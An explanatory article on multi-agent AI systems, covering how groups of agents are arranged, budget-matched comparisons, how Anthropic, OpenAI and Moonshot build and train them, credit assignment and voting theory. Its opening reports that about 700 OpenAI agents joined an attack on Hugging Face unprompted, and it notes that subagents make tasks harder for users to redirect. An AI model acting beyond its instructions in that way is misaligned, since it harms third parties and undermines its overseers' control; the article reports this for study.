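# Multi-agent AI systems: what groups of AI agents can do, how laboratories build them, and why they may surprise

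## What a multi-agent AI system is

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, often copies of one model, that divide a task or exchange messages while they work on it. Two events in 2026 drew wide attention to such groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 700 agents run by the AI company OpenAI joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. In September, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found a proof that settles a famous open problem about how fluids move, 88 hours after the effort began.

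In both cases we want to know whether the group did something a single agent could not have done, or was only faster, and whether it created dangers its members would not have created alone.

### Agents and the software around them

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. On its own, it writes one answer and stops. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a terminal, so it can take many steps towards a goal. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

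Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. At step *t* the model reads the history of the task so far, *h*ₜ, and picks an action *a*ₜ, say a search. The environment returns an observation *o*ₜ, here the search results, and the software appends both to the history:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The model then reads the longer history and picks its next action.

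The history cannot grow beyond the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills, even before it is full. One remedy is for the agent to summarise its history and carry on from the summary. Another is to hand part of the job to a second agent with an empty window, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and send back one or two thousand. This is a practical reason for building groups, but the first agent never sees what the second leaves out of its summary. Kim and colleagues call this loss, together with the effort of keeping agents coordinated, a "coordination tax".

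In their terms, a system is multi-agent if it contains more than one such loop, each with its own history, contributing to a joint result. A model that criticises and rewrites its own draft is still one agent, because it works in a single loop. People often call a group of dozens or thousands of agents a "swarm", a term with no exact definition.

Three more terms matter for judging groups. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and, in a group, a way to send messages. Test-time compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A single agent can use more of it by reasoning for longer, and a group uses more by running several loops at once. A verifier is a test, proof checker or scorer that determines whether, or how well, an attempt succeeded. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line, provides an unusually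 strict verifier. Many useful tasks have a poor verifier or none.

### Four ways to arrange three agents

Suppose a doctor wants to know which randomised trials have tested whether vitamin D prevents falls in people over seventy, and whether most of them found a benefit. She has three agents, A, B and C, each with access to the medical literature. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

She can give all three agents the same question and no way to communicate. A returns nine trials, B eleven and C eight, and somebody has to turn the three answers into one. If a verifier can score the answers, the usual method is best-of-N, which runs N independent attempts and keeps the one that scores highest. A script could confirm that every cited trial exists in a public registry, but it could not detect missing trials, so it would be a weak verifier. In the independent arrangement that Kim and colleagues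 tested, the software joined the agents' outputs without comparing them, which separates the effect of parallel work from any effect of checking.

With a vote, the harness also compares the agents' answers and reports the majority's. If A and B conclude that most trials found a benefit and C disagrees, it reports a benefit. In a debate, each agent reads the other two answers and revises its own, for a fixed number of rounds. A and C can then learn about trials that only B found, but they can also pick up B's mistakes. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which agents deferred to an incorrect majority.

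Alternatively, A can act as an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their reports. A assigns B the trials published before 2010 and C the later ones, removes duplicates from their results, and sends another request if it notices a gap. The quality of the result depends heavily on how well A describes the parts. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that when the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker looked into the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The workers in that system could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent had to wait for a whole batch to finish before continuing.

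In a flat team nobody is in charge, and the agents share a log or forum. Park and colleagues give identical agents the same instruction and shared files. Each agent claims a numbered slot, declares an approach that differs from those already claimed, and posts its findings, failures and scores as it works. For the doctor's question, A might search databases, B might follow the reference lists of older reviews, and C might start from trial registries. If C posts that two of the papers describe the same trial, A and B can correct their counts at once. Under an orchestrator, C's discovery would reach B late or not at all, and independent agents would never share it.

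These arrangements differ a good deal in how much computation they use, which Kim and colleagues measure in calls to the model. If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* steps, independent attempts need about *n* × *k* calls, a debate of *d* rounds needs about *d* × *n* × *k*, and an orchestrator that directs *n* workers for *r* rounds needs about *r* × *n* × *k*, plus its own calls. With three agents, twenty steps and two rounds, independent attempts need roughly 60 calls and debate or orchestration needs 120 or slightly more, against 20 for one agent. So when the quality of their answers is compared with a single agent's, the groups have already had three to six times as much computation.

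### Sooner, better, or otherwise out of reach

People who say that a group "works better" may mean any of three things.

They may mean a speed gain, where the group reaches the same result as one agent would, but sooner. For example, Anthropic reports that running several workers and several tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries.

They may mean a better result for the same budget. Say the doctor allows sixty steps in total, and the team finds twelve trials while a single agent finds nine. If the single agent would have found all twelve with a hundred steps, the team has saved her money but hasn't done anything a single agent couldn't do.

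Or they may mean a capability gain, where the group reaches a result that one agent does not reach with the same or a larger budget. For example, the single agent might stall at nine trials however long it ran, perhaps because abstracts had filled its context window and it had lost track of what it had counted.

A comparison cannot separate these claims if the group uses more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's best-known result, from an internal research evaluation, a group led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic also reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the group had roughly 3.75 times the tokens of the single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.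 The published figures don't show how much of the 90.2% improvement would have remained if the single agent had used as many tokens as the group.

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues in reply that using extra tokens is part of the purpose of multiple agents, since language models could not make good use of that many tokens within one context. If so, starting more agents is simply how to use a large token budget. But I think this shows only that one long run is not a sufficient baseline, because independent attempts can also use a large budget without coordination.

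If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. If a verifier can pick out the successful attempt, a coordinated team of three such agents that also scores 49% has gained nothing from coordinating.

A budget-matched comparison therefore gives the single agent and the group the same resources, and ideally it includes both one long run and a set of independent attempts. It also has to specify which resource is matched, because matching one can leave another unequal. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. Park and colleagues gave every agent the same limit on moves in a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and their teams used nearly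 twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents.

Capability gains are the hardest to establish, because no finite number of failures proves that an agent would never succeed. In one of the games that Park and colleagues used, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while teams of five solved the game 65% of the time. At 95% confidence, 64 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, five independent attempts would produce a success only about 21% of the time, so more tries alone are a poor explanation for the team's results with that game and that model.

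Deadlines blur the distinction, because if a result is useful only this week, a group that finds it by Friday has achieved something a slower agent has not. The newsletter Understanding AI makes a similar point about AI research, where faster experiments could lead to a more capable next model.

### Earlier work on groups of agents

Research on groups of programs is much older than language models. In the mid-1970s, researchers in the new field of distributed artificial intelligence began studying how to divide a problem among programs and combine their partial solutions. In one common scheme, a program announced a task, the programs able to do it replied with bids, and the announcer awarded a contract. Engineers fixed the format of these messages in advance, so the exchanges were predictable but limited to what the designers had foreseen.

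Other researchers trained agents by having them play games against each other or against copies of themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way in 2017. Noam Brown worked on poker and on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, before he became the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent research. Games suit this training because the final score is a nearly perfect check on whether an agent succeeded.

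Once chat models could follow instructions in ordinary language, researchers could build a group of agents by writing prompts. CAMEL (2023) had one model play a user giving instructions and another play the assistant carrying them out. MetaGPT (2023) gave its agents the job titles of a software firm. Other researchers had copies of a model debate each other, with mixed results. In most of these systems, people wrote the roles and the order of turns, and the models were not specially trained to work together. By August 2025, Epoch AI expected these hand-written structures to be replaced by models that learn to coordinate.

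### What each kind of evidence can show

Controlled experiments come closest to separating speed from capability, because the experimenter can hold the model, tools and budget fixed and change only the communication. But they are expensive, so they tend to use small teams and models that are no longer the strongest, and a finding about five agents may not hold for five thousand. Theory can help here by identifying the conditions under which a group should outperform its members, but it cannot establish how often real tasks meet those conditions.

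A developer's report of a large run can show that a group of agents achieved something, but rarely that the group was necessary. Understanding AI reports that Brown had no evidence that the fluid problem needed 10,000 agents; 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the cost. Similarly, observational studies, which examine what agents write and do while they work, can document how agents divided the work but not how the same agents would have done without dividing it.

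Incident investigations provide detail that no laboratory study would have planned for, but only within the limits the investigators accept. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the main outside report on the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt explains that their agreement with the company did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards. An investigation of this kind can prove that a behaviour is possible, but a single incident can't show how often it occurs. Studies of risk often create the dangerous situation on purpose, which helps researchers find the cause of a failure but reveals little about how common it is in ordinary use.

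Economic models use assumptions about groups to make forecasts. Many rely on the parallelisability exponent λ, where the speed of the work is proportional to the number of workers raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, a hundred agents work a hundred times as fast as one. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running one recent OpenAI model, according to Understanding AI. In that range, a hundred agents work 10 to 25 times as fast as one.

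## How AI companies build and train groups of agents

A company that wants several agents to cooperate can put prompts in the harness that tell ordinary models how to divide the work. It can also train a model in groups, so that the model learns when to divide a task and which parts to hand to other agents. The best-known systems of 2025 relied on prompts. By September 2026, two developers, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had said that they train for coordination, but only Moonshot had explained its method in any detail.

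### Coordination written into the harness

Anthropic's Research feature, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's own documents, is a typical hand-built group. A lead agent plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context window, because the harness cuts off the history beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts and directs other agents, called subagents. It gives each one a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task.

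Three to five subagents usually search at the same time. After each search, a subagent reasons about what it found, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. The lead agent merges the findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent matches each claim in the draft to a source document.

Anthropic's example of a question that suits this design is to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent that searched one item after another failed.

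Most of the engineering went into prompts, which Anthropic describes as its main way to improve the agents. Early agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted one another with updates. The engineers responded with rules about how much effort to spend. A simple fact calls for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison for two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research for more than ten subagents. Human testers noticed that the agents chose websites built to rank well in search engines over academic papers, so the engineers added rules about sources. Anthropic also recommends that subagents save long results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, because information can get lost when one agent summarises another's work.

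Anthropic says groups of agents achieve results such as the 90.2% advantage on its internal test mainly because they use enough tokens on a problem. It also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 produced a larger improvement than doubling the older model's token budget. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from a better model than from a bigger group.

Hand-written coordination was also fragile, because small changes to the lead agent could alter the subagents' behaviour in ways the engineers did not predict. In 2025 Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for groups of agents, because it has fewer parts that can be done independently and because the models were not yet good at delegating to one another in real time.

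### The case against hand-built structures

Noam Brown had objected to this style of engineering before Anthropic described its system. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called many existing approaches "very heuristic" and complained that they ignored the bitter lesson, computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that improve with more computation tend to overtake methods that rely on rules people write. Applied to groups, the argument suggests that developers should give agents a way to communicate and plenty of training, then let them decide how to divide the work.

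Brown had high hopes for the approach. He compared the models of 2025 to cavemen, who had roughly the same brains as people today but had not yet built a civilisation through thousands of years of cooperation and competition. The comparison gives little indication of how soon groups of agents could do anything similar, or how much they would gain from it.

Brown also said that developers could not simply copy the training that produced the best Go and chess programs. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays against itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat. Outside such games, he said, such a strategy isn't useful, and the same self-play applied to mathematics would produce strange behaviour. Three agents searching for every vitamin D trial have no opponent to beat, so they need a different measure of success and some way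 to share it.

In a fuller argument in August 2025, Epoch AI said it expected training to make prompts that assign roles to agents unnecessary. Training had already done this for "let's think step by step", which users of older models used to add to their questions. Companies were also spending more and more on training, and could use some of that money to train models to work together. Epoch AI also argued that an agent that has seen the task has more information about how many helpers it needs, and of what kind, than an engineer who wrote the rules months earlier.

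The analogy with step-by-step prompts relies on a single precedent, and Epoch AI conceded two possible limits. The first is that many customers may prefer a cheaper answer to a better one. The second is that groups help most when a task splits into parts that share little context. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks split this way, though Epoch AI believed that most economically important ones could. It forecast that a major laboratory might announce models trained to coordinate within a year or two. Moonshot published such a model about five months later.

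### Training models alongside other agents

Most of what OpenAI has said about its own training comes from Brown's interviews in 2026, which Understanding AI summarises. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages, and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown recalled that the agents began to talk to each other during this training. He counted this among the moments that had impressed him most, along with the arrival of reasoning models.

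He also called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and when messages from other agents interrupted their work, they tended to carry on by themselves.

The explanation is plausible given how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a scorer rewards the successful attempts, and training makes the actions in those attempts more likely. An agent that trains alone learns to produce a long chain of reasoning, and it receives new text only from its own tools. Messages from other agents arrive without a request and may be wrong or irrelevant. Since the model never earned a reward for reading such messages, it had no opportunity to learn which to act on and which to ignore.

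Brown attributed the later improvement mainly to models that had become more general and more capable, and he gave them over 90% of the credit for the result on fluid motion. He did not say what else OpenAI had changed, how many agents trained together, what tasks they trained on, or how the company divided rewards among them. This makes it hard to judge how much of the agents' present behaviour comes from special training and how much from better models.

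### Deciding which agent earned the reward

When several agents share one reward, the training software has to determine whose actions earned it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It also arises with a single agent, because any one of a hundred steps might have been decisive, but it is much harder with a group.

Suppose agents B and C each research half of the doctor's question, and the group earns a reward of 1 only if both halves are right. The software runs the task four times and compares each reward with the average, which is 0.25. (The numbers are invented.)

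| Attempt | B's half | C's half | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | right | wrong | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | wrong | right | 0 | −0.25 |

If both agents receive the same signal, B is penalised in attempts 2 and 3 for correct work. B's correct work still scores higher on average than its incorrect work, at about +0.08 compared with −0.25, but four attempts are too few for a reliable average. Had C also failed in attempt 1, all four rewards would have been zero, and neither agent would have learned anything.

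Noise from the other agents makes each agent's contribution harder to detect in a larger group. Suppose the reward is more generous, equal to the share of agents that get their part right, and each agent succeeds half the time. With 5 agents, one agent's success raises the reward by 0.2, and the luck of the other four typically moves it by 0.2 too. With 101 agents, one success raises the reward by about 0.01, while the luck of the others typically moves it by about 0.05. The software would need about 25 times as many attempts to detect an agent's contribution equally well. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls this effect credit diffusion and expects it to worsen as the record of a group's work gets longer, but gives no exact rate because that depends on the kind of noise.

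One remedy is to ask what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently. In attempt 2, replacing B's correct half with a wrong one leaves the reward at 0, so B deserves no blame. Replacing C's wrong half with a correct one raises the reward to 1, so C is at fault. In attempt 1, removing either agent's correct work loses the whole reward, so this method would credit each agent with all of it. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, and gives each of them 0.5.

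Such comparisons need extra runs or a reliable estimate of their outcome. The Shapley value for ten agents involves 1,024 possible subgroups. In open-ended work, changing one message also changes everything that follows it. Zhang points out that the same difficulty arises when an orchestrator decides whether to start a subagent. If it starts one, the record contains only the result with the subagent, so that run can't be used to determine whether the orchestrator would have done better alone.

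Research on these questions is at an early stage. Among the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, only two attach a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message. He found no method that explicitly trains a group to decide when to stop. His collection covers only a selection of the published literature, but it suggests that the literature cannot fill the gaps in OpenAI's account. The academic methods mostly train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, far shorter than the runs companies advertise.

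### Moonshot's answer: train only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI avoids much of the problem by training only one agent in the group. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the technical report on a Moonshot model that anyone can download, describes an orchestrator that can create subagents and assign them tasks. During training, the subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so they do their tasks without learning from them. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares this arrangement to a football team that trains only the coach. The orchestrator treats the subagents' reports like web search results.

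The Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is right does not show which subagents worked well. Keeping the subagents fixed narrows the problem to working out which of the orchestrator's decisions mattered. To save computation, the team started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

Rewarding only the final answer caused trouble of its own. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to delegate often does better alone, so it may stop trying to delegate, a failure that the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. The team therefore added a bonus for starting subagents. But a bonus of that kind invites the orchestrator to start dozens of them with nothing useful to do, which the team calls spurious parallelism. A further bonus for finished subtasks counters it. In simplified form:

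reward = *w*₁ × (bonus for starting subagents) + *w*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ shrink to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the quality of the result counts.

The team also limits how long a run may take, measured in what it calls critical steps. It divides a run into stages, and at each stage it adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

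critical steps = Σₜ ( *S*ₜ(orchestrator) + maxᵢ *S*ₜ(subagent *i*) )

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 steps. Dividing the subagents' 52 steps more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18, lowers the count to 19. Starting more subagents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest branch. The training tasks required wide searches or several lines of reasoning, and a single agent would have struggled to complete them within its limit. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to delegate.

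On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the group scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the group scored 79.0% while the single agent scored 72.7%, and the group reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. The largest relative gain, from 41.6% to 58.3%, came on Moonshot's own test, whose tasks the company designed to reward dividing the work.

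Most of the group's advantage on BrowseComp seems to come from getting around the context window, which one agent can also do, although the Kimi Team presents these results as capability gains. A single agent that discarded its history when its context window filled up scored 74.9%, closing about four fifths of the gap to the group. The group reached its score in fewer critical steps, but because the limit applies to critical steps rather than to all steps, it may do far more work in total than the single agent it is compared with.

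*SwarmBench* (2026), an independent test, also shows that running more agents at once does not necessarily save more time. It uses various models as orchestrators and measures the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved compared with doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The researchers conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of agents, since an orchestrator also has to avoid needless waiting and repetition.

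According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the model can direct up to 100 subagents, without predefined roles, over up to 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang reports that the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps and added a preview in which agents from other companies can join. Moonshot has not disclosed how K2.6's training differed. Zhang considers K2.5 the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator but says the published details are not enough to reproduce it.

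Freezing the subagents also means they never learn to ask for clarification, warn the orchestrator of a bad plan or help each other. Each works in its own context and reports to the orchestrator, so this is a trained version of the orchestrator arrangement. The OpenAI agents that Brown describes message each other and choose their own structure. This may be more flexible, but it leaves the developer with the full credit-assignment problem.

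### What other products offer

OpenAI sells smaller groups of agents than the groups of thousands it has used internally. Its model GPT‑5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, has a setting called ultra that runs four agents in parallel by default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that ultra scored 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line, against 88.8% for one agent. Ultra scored 92.2% against 90.4% on BrowseComp, and 74.3% against 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, which asks agents to demonstrate security flaws in complex software. These gains cut the failure rate by about 28%, 19% and 11% respectively.

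OpenAI says that ultra uses more tokens to produce stronger results and finish faster. Its charts compare ultra with one agent rather than with four independent attempts, so the contribution of coordination itself is unknown. Ultra's lead over a single agent on Terminal-Bench is also only 3.1 points, while the published score of the smaller model GPT‑5.6 Terra rose by 4.9 points between June and July, whatever the cause. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), which charts the figures OpenAI gave in June, has Terra at 82.5%, and OpenAI's July table has it at 87.4%.

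OpenAI has not published a typical token count for ultra. At Sol's price of $30 per million output tokens, four agents that each wrote 100,000 tokens would cost $12 for output alone, against $3 for one. OpenAI estimated the times in the comparison by simulation rather than measuring them on customers' tasks. Developers can build similar groups through a test version of OpenAI's programming interface, in which the model runs subagents and combines their work within a single request. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say how it trained Sol to coordinate or whether Sol received the group training that Brown described.

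In Anthropic's Claude Code, a lead agent assigns programming subtasks to subagents and collects the results. Some subagents are ready-made for exploring code and planning, and users can define others. Two agents can change the same file, a problem that does not arise in web research. Epoch AI noted that users could give each agent its own copy of the code or its own files, but regarded this as a stopgap. Anthropic has since used larger groups. It ran sixteen copies of Claude in parallel to build a compiler, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares groups of 10, 30 and 100 agents.

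Those runs do not show whether Anthropic trains Claude to coordinate. Zhang found no answer in Anthropic's public material on Claude Code, although it describes the subagents and the teams. He also cites Anthropic's warning that subagents make it harder for users to follow and redirect a task while it runs. The research he collected includes no attempt to train groups to be easier to redirect.

According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post to a public bulletin board, send each other private messages, and consult a shared library of successful submissions. The harness provided these features, and their presence is not evidence that Google trained the model to use them.

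xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, as Epoch AI described it in 2025, ran several agents in parallel on the same task. That is closer to independent attempts than to a team. Epoch AI found it more impressive and more reliable than a single copy of the model.

The table sets these systems side by side. A dash means that the developer's figure is not known.

| System | Who sets the structure | What the developer trains for coordination | Number of agents | Stated cost |
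|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research (2025) | Engineers' prompts, then a lead agent | Nothing described; engineers adjusted prompts | One to more than ten subagents | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Claude Code | Lead agent and user | Undisclosed | 16 in the compiler project | – |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol ultra | OpenAI sets the default number; the model coordinates | Undisclosed | 4 by default, 16 in some tests | More tokens than one agent; $5 per million input and $30 per million output |
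| OpenAI's internal groups | The agents themselves | Models trained alongside other agents; reward undisclosed | About 10,000 in the largest known run | – |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | Trained orchestrator | The orchestrator only | Up to 100 subagents | – |
| Google DeepMind's experiment | Agents, using a shared board, messages and library | Undisclosed | 100 | – |
| Grok 4 Heavy (2025) | Harness gives every agent the same task | Undisclosed | Several | – |

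## Theories of why a group could do more than its members

Most published scores cannot show what coordination adds, so this section covers what theory predicts about which kinds of task a group should do better on and what has to be true of its members.

### More attempts

A group gets more tries than one agent. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which can become large even when *p* is small. An agent that proves a certain theorem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of proving it at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 300.

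A correct answer is only useful if somebody can recognise it. If one of 100 proofs is valid, the proof checker Lean can pick it out. Without a verifier, a random choice among the 100 answers is right 1% of the time, which is no better than a single attempt. A weak verifier helps a little. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about six of the 100, only one of them correct.

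*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much a verifier could help. At least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses.

The formula must also use the agent's success rate on each theorem as *p*, rather than its average across theorems. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of proving each theorem in half of a large set and can't prove the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. With a hundred attempts at each theorem, it would prove about 43% of the set, and further attempts could never raise that figure above 50%.

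One agent that makes 100 attempts in a row has the same 63% chance of success as 100 agents working at once, so this argument supports a gain in speed and involves no cooperation. Agents that pass on verified partial results can succeed more often than the formula predicts, especially on long tasks.

### Voting

When there is no verifier, a group can vote. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: there are two options, every voter picks one, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and none influences another or responds to a common influence. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

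*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, the majority is wrong more often than a single voter.

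| Each voter is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |

Copies of one model break the independence condition because they learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time overall. Six questions in ten are easy, and each copy gets them right 90% of the time. The other four contain a trap, and each copy gets them right only 15% of the time. A vote among many copies will get nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the trap questions wrong, so it will score about 60%, no better than a single copy.

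*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. If shared errors never push the group below 50% on any question, correlation only slows the vote's approach to the right answer. If some questions mislead most of the copies together, those questions stay lost however many copies vote. The paper also gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote share fluctuates:

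*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

The correlation between voters, γ, is 0 if they vote independently and 1 if they always agree. At γ = 0.3, ten voters are equivalent to 2.7 independent voters, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3. A group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/γ independent voters.

Measurements suggest that even different models make strongly correlated errors. In the Colombian study, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single member. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided only two effective votes. The researchers estimated each judge's typical errors from 1,000 labelled items, then simulated how well the panel would have voted if the judges had made those errors independently. The simulation accounted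 for each item's difficulty, so the gap between the simulated and real panels is not explained solely by some items being hard for every judge.

Giving copies of a model different inputs can make their errors less correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model in three setups, each with different examples or context, to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Between 24% and 30% of each setup's errors were made by neither of the others, and a majority vote reached 87.7%, more than any setup alone. The improvement didn't require a second model, so it is relevant to groups made of copies.

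An organisation can also change the number of votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks and used it to choose thresholds according to whether a false approval or a false rejection does more harm. A company worried about dangerous software changes could require four approvals out of five. But a stricter threshold does little against a flaw that all five reviewers overlook for the same reason. Letting the reviewers talk first may make matters worse. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* warns that groups of agents may be prone to groupthink.

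### Dividing the work

Unlike voters, who all do the same job, a group that divides a job can take on more material than one context window holds. Suppose the doctor's question about vitamin D requires 60 papers of 10,000 tokens each. That is 600,000 tokens, three times the window that Anthropic's Research agents had. Four agents can read 15 papers each and send the orchestrator 2,000 tokens apiece, so it reads only 8,000 tokens.

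The summaries may still omit an important detail, such as a registration number showing that two papers describe the same trial. A single agent could also do this work by reading 15 papers, writing a summary, clearing its context window and continuing with the next papers. It would produce the same 8,000 tokens of notes but take about four times as long. Separate contexts add capability only when working in sequence fails, for instance because the agent's notes become muddled or it misses a deadline.

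Dividing a task could also make it easier, since each agent faces a smaller problem. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) works out when small improvements to the parts add up to a good whole. In its scheme, each agent is responsible for one part, or block, of a shared solution. In every round, the agents start from the same frozen version of the solution, and each searches for a better version of its own block. A verifier then computes how each proposal would change the loss, a number that measures how bad the whole solution is, and a coordinator merges proposals that do not interfere with one another.

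The coordinator can't accept every improvement. Suppose one half of a program works in inches and the other in centimetres. Agent B converts its half to centimetres while agent C converts its half to inches. Either change alone would have fixed the program, but with both, the two halves still use different units.

The agents also need information about how their changes affect everyone else, which Ilin and Richtárik call a correction. If this information is inaccurate, the team may stop improving at some distance from the best solution. Their proof has a further condition:

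Σ *D*ᵦ(*x*) ≥ μ Δ(*x*)

Δ(*x*) is the gap between the current solution's loss and the lowest possible loss, *D*ᵦ(*x*) is the most that one agent could reduce the loss by changing only its own block, and μ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. If the loss is 100 points above the minimum and μ is 0.43, the improvements available to the agents separately must add up to at least 43 points. The condition fails when two modules share an interface that works only if both change at once. Neither agent can then make progress alone, but a single agent in charge of both modules could.

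Ilin and Richtárik tried the scheme on robots that had to cross a shared floor without colliding. Each agent received a correction listing the collisions the verifier had found. Teams of three agents running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B found collision-free routes in every run, and their routes were better than those of one agent controlling all the robots. Without corrections, the same teams rarely avoided collisions. On a larger task, six agents finished about twice as fast as one. The coordinator cut the team's time by roughly another 30% by testing combinations of proposals and keeping the best. The team then reached good solutions sooner than single agents searching in parallel.

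This is good evidence that dividing a task can help under favourable conditions, which here were an exact verifier and a task that came in natural pieces. Ilin and Richtárik accept that a team uses more resources in total, but compare it to a construction crew that finishes what one builder would complete slowly or never.

### What coordination costs

Some work has to happen in order. If a fraction *s* of a task is sequential and the rest divides perfectly among *N* agents, Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speed-up:

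speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

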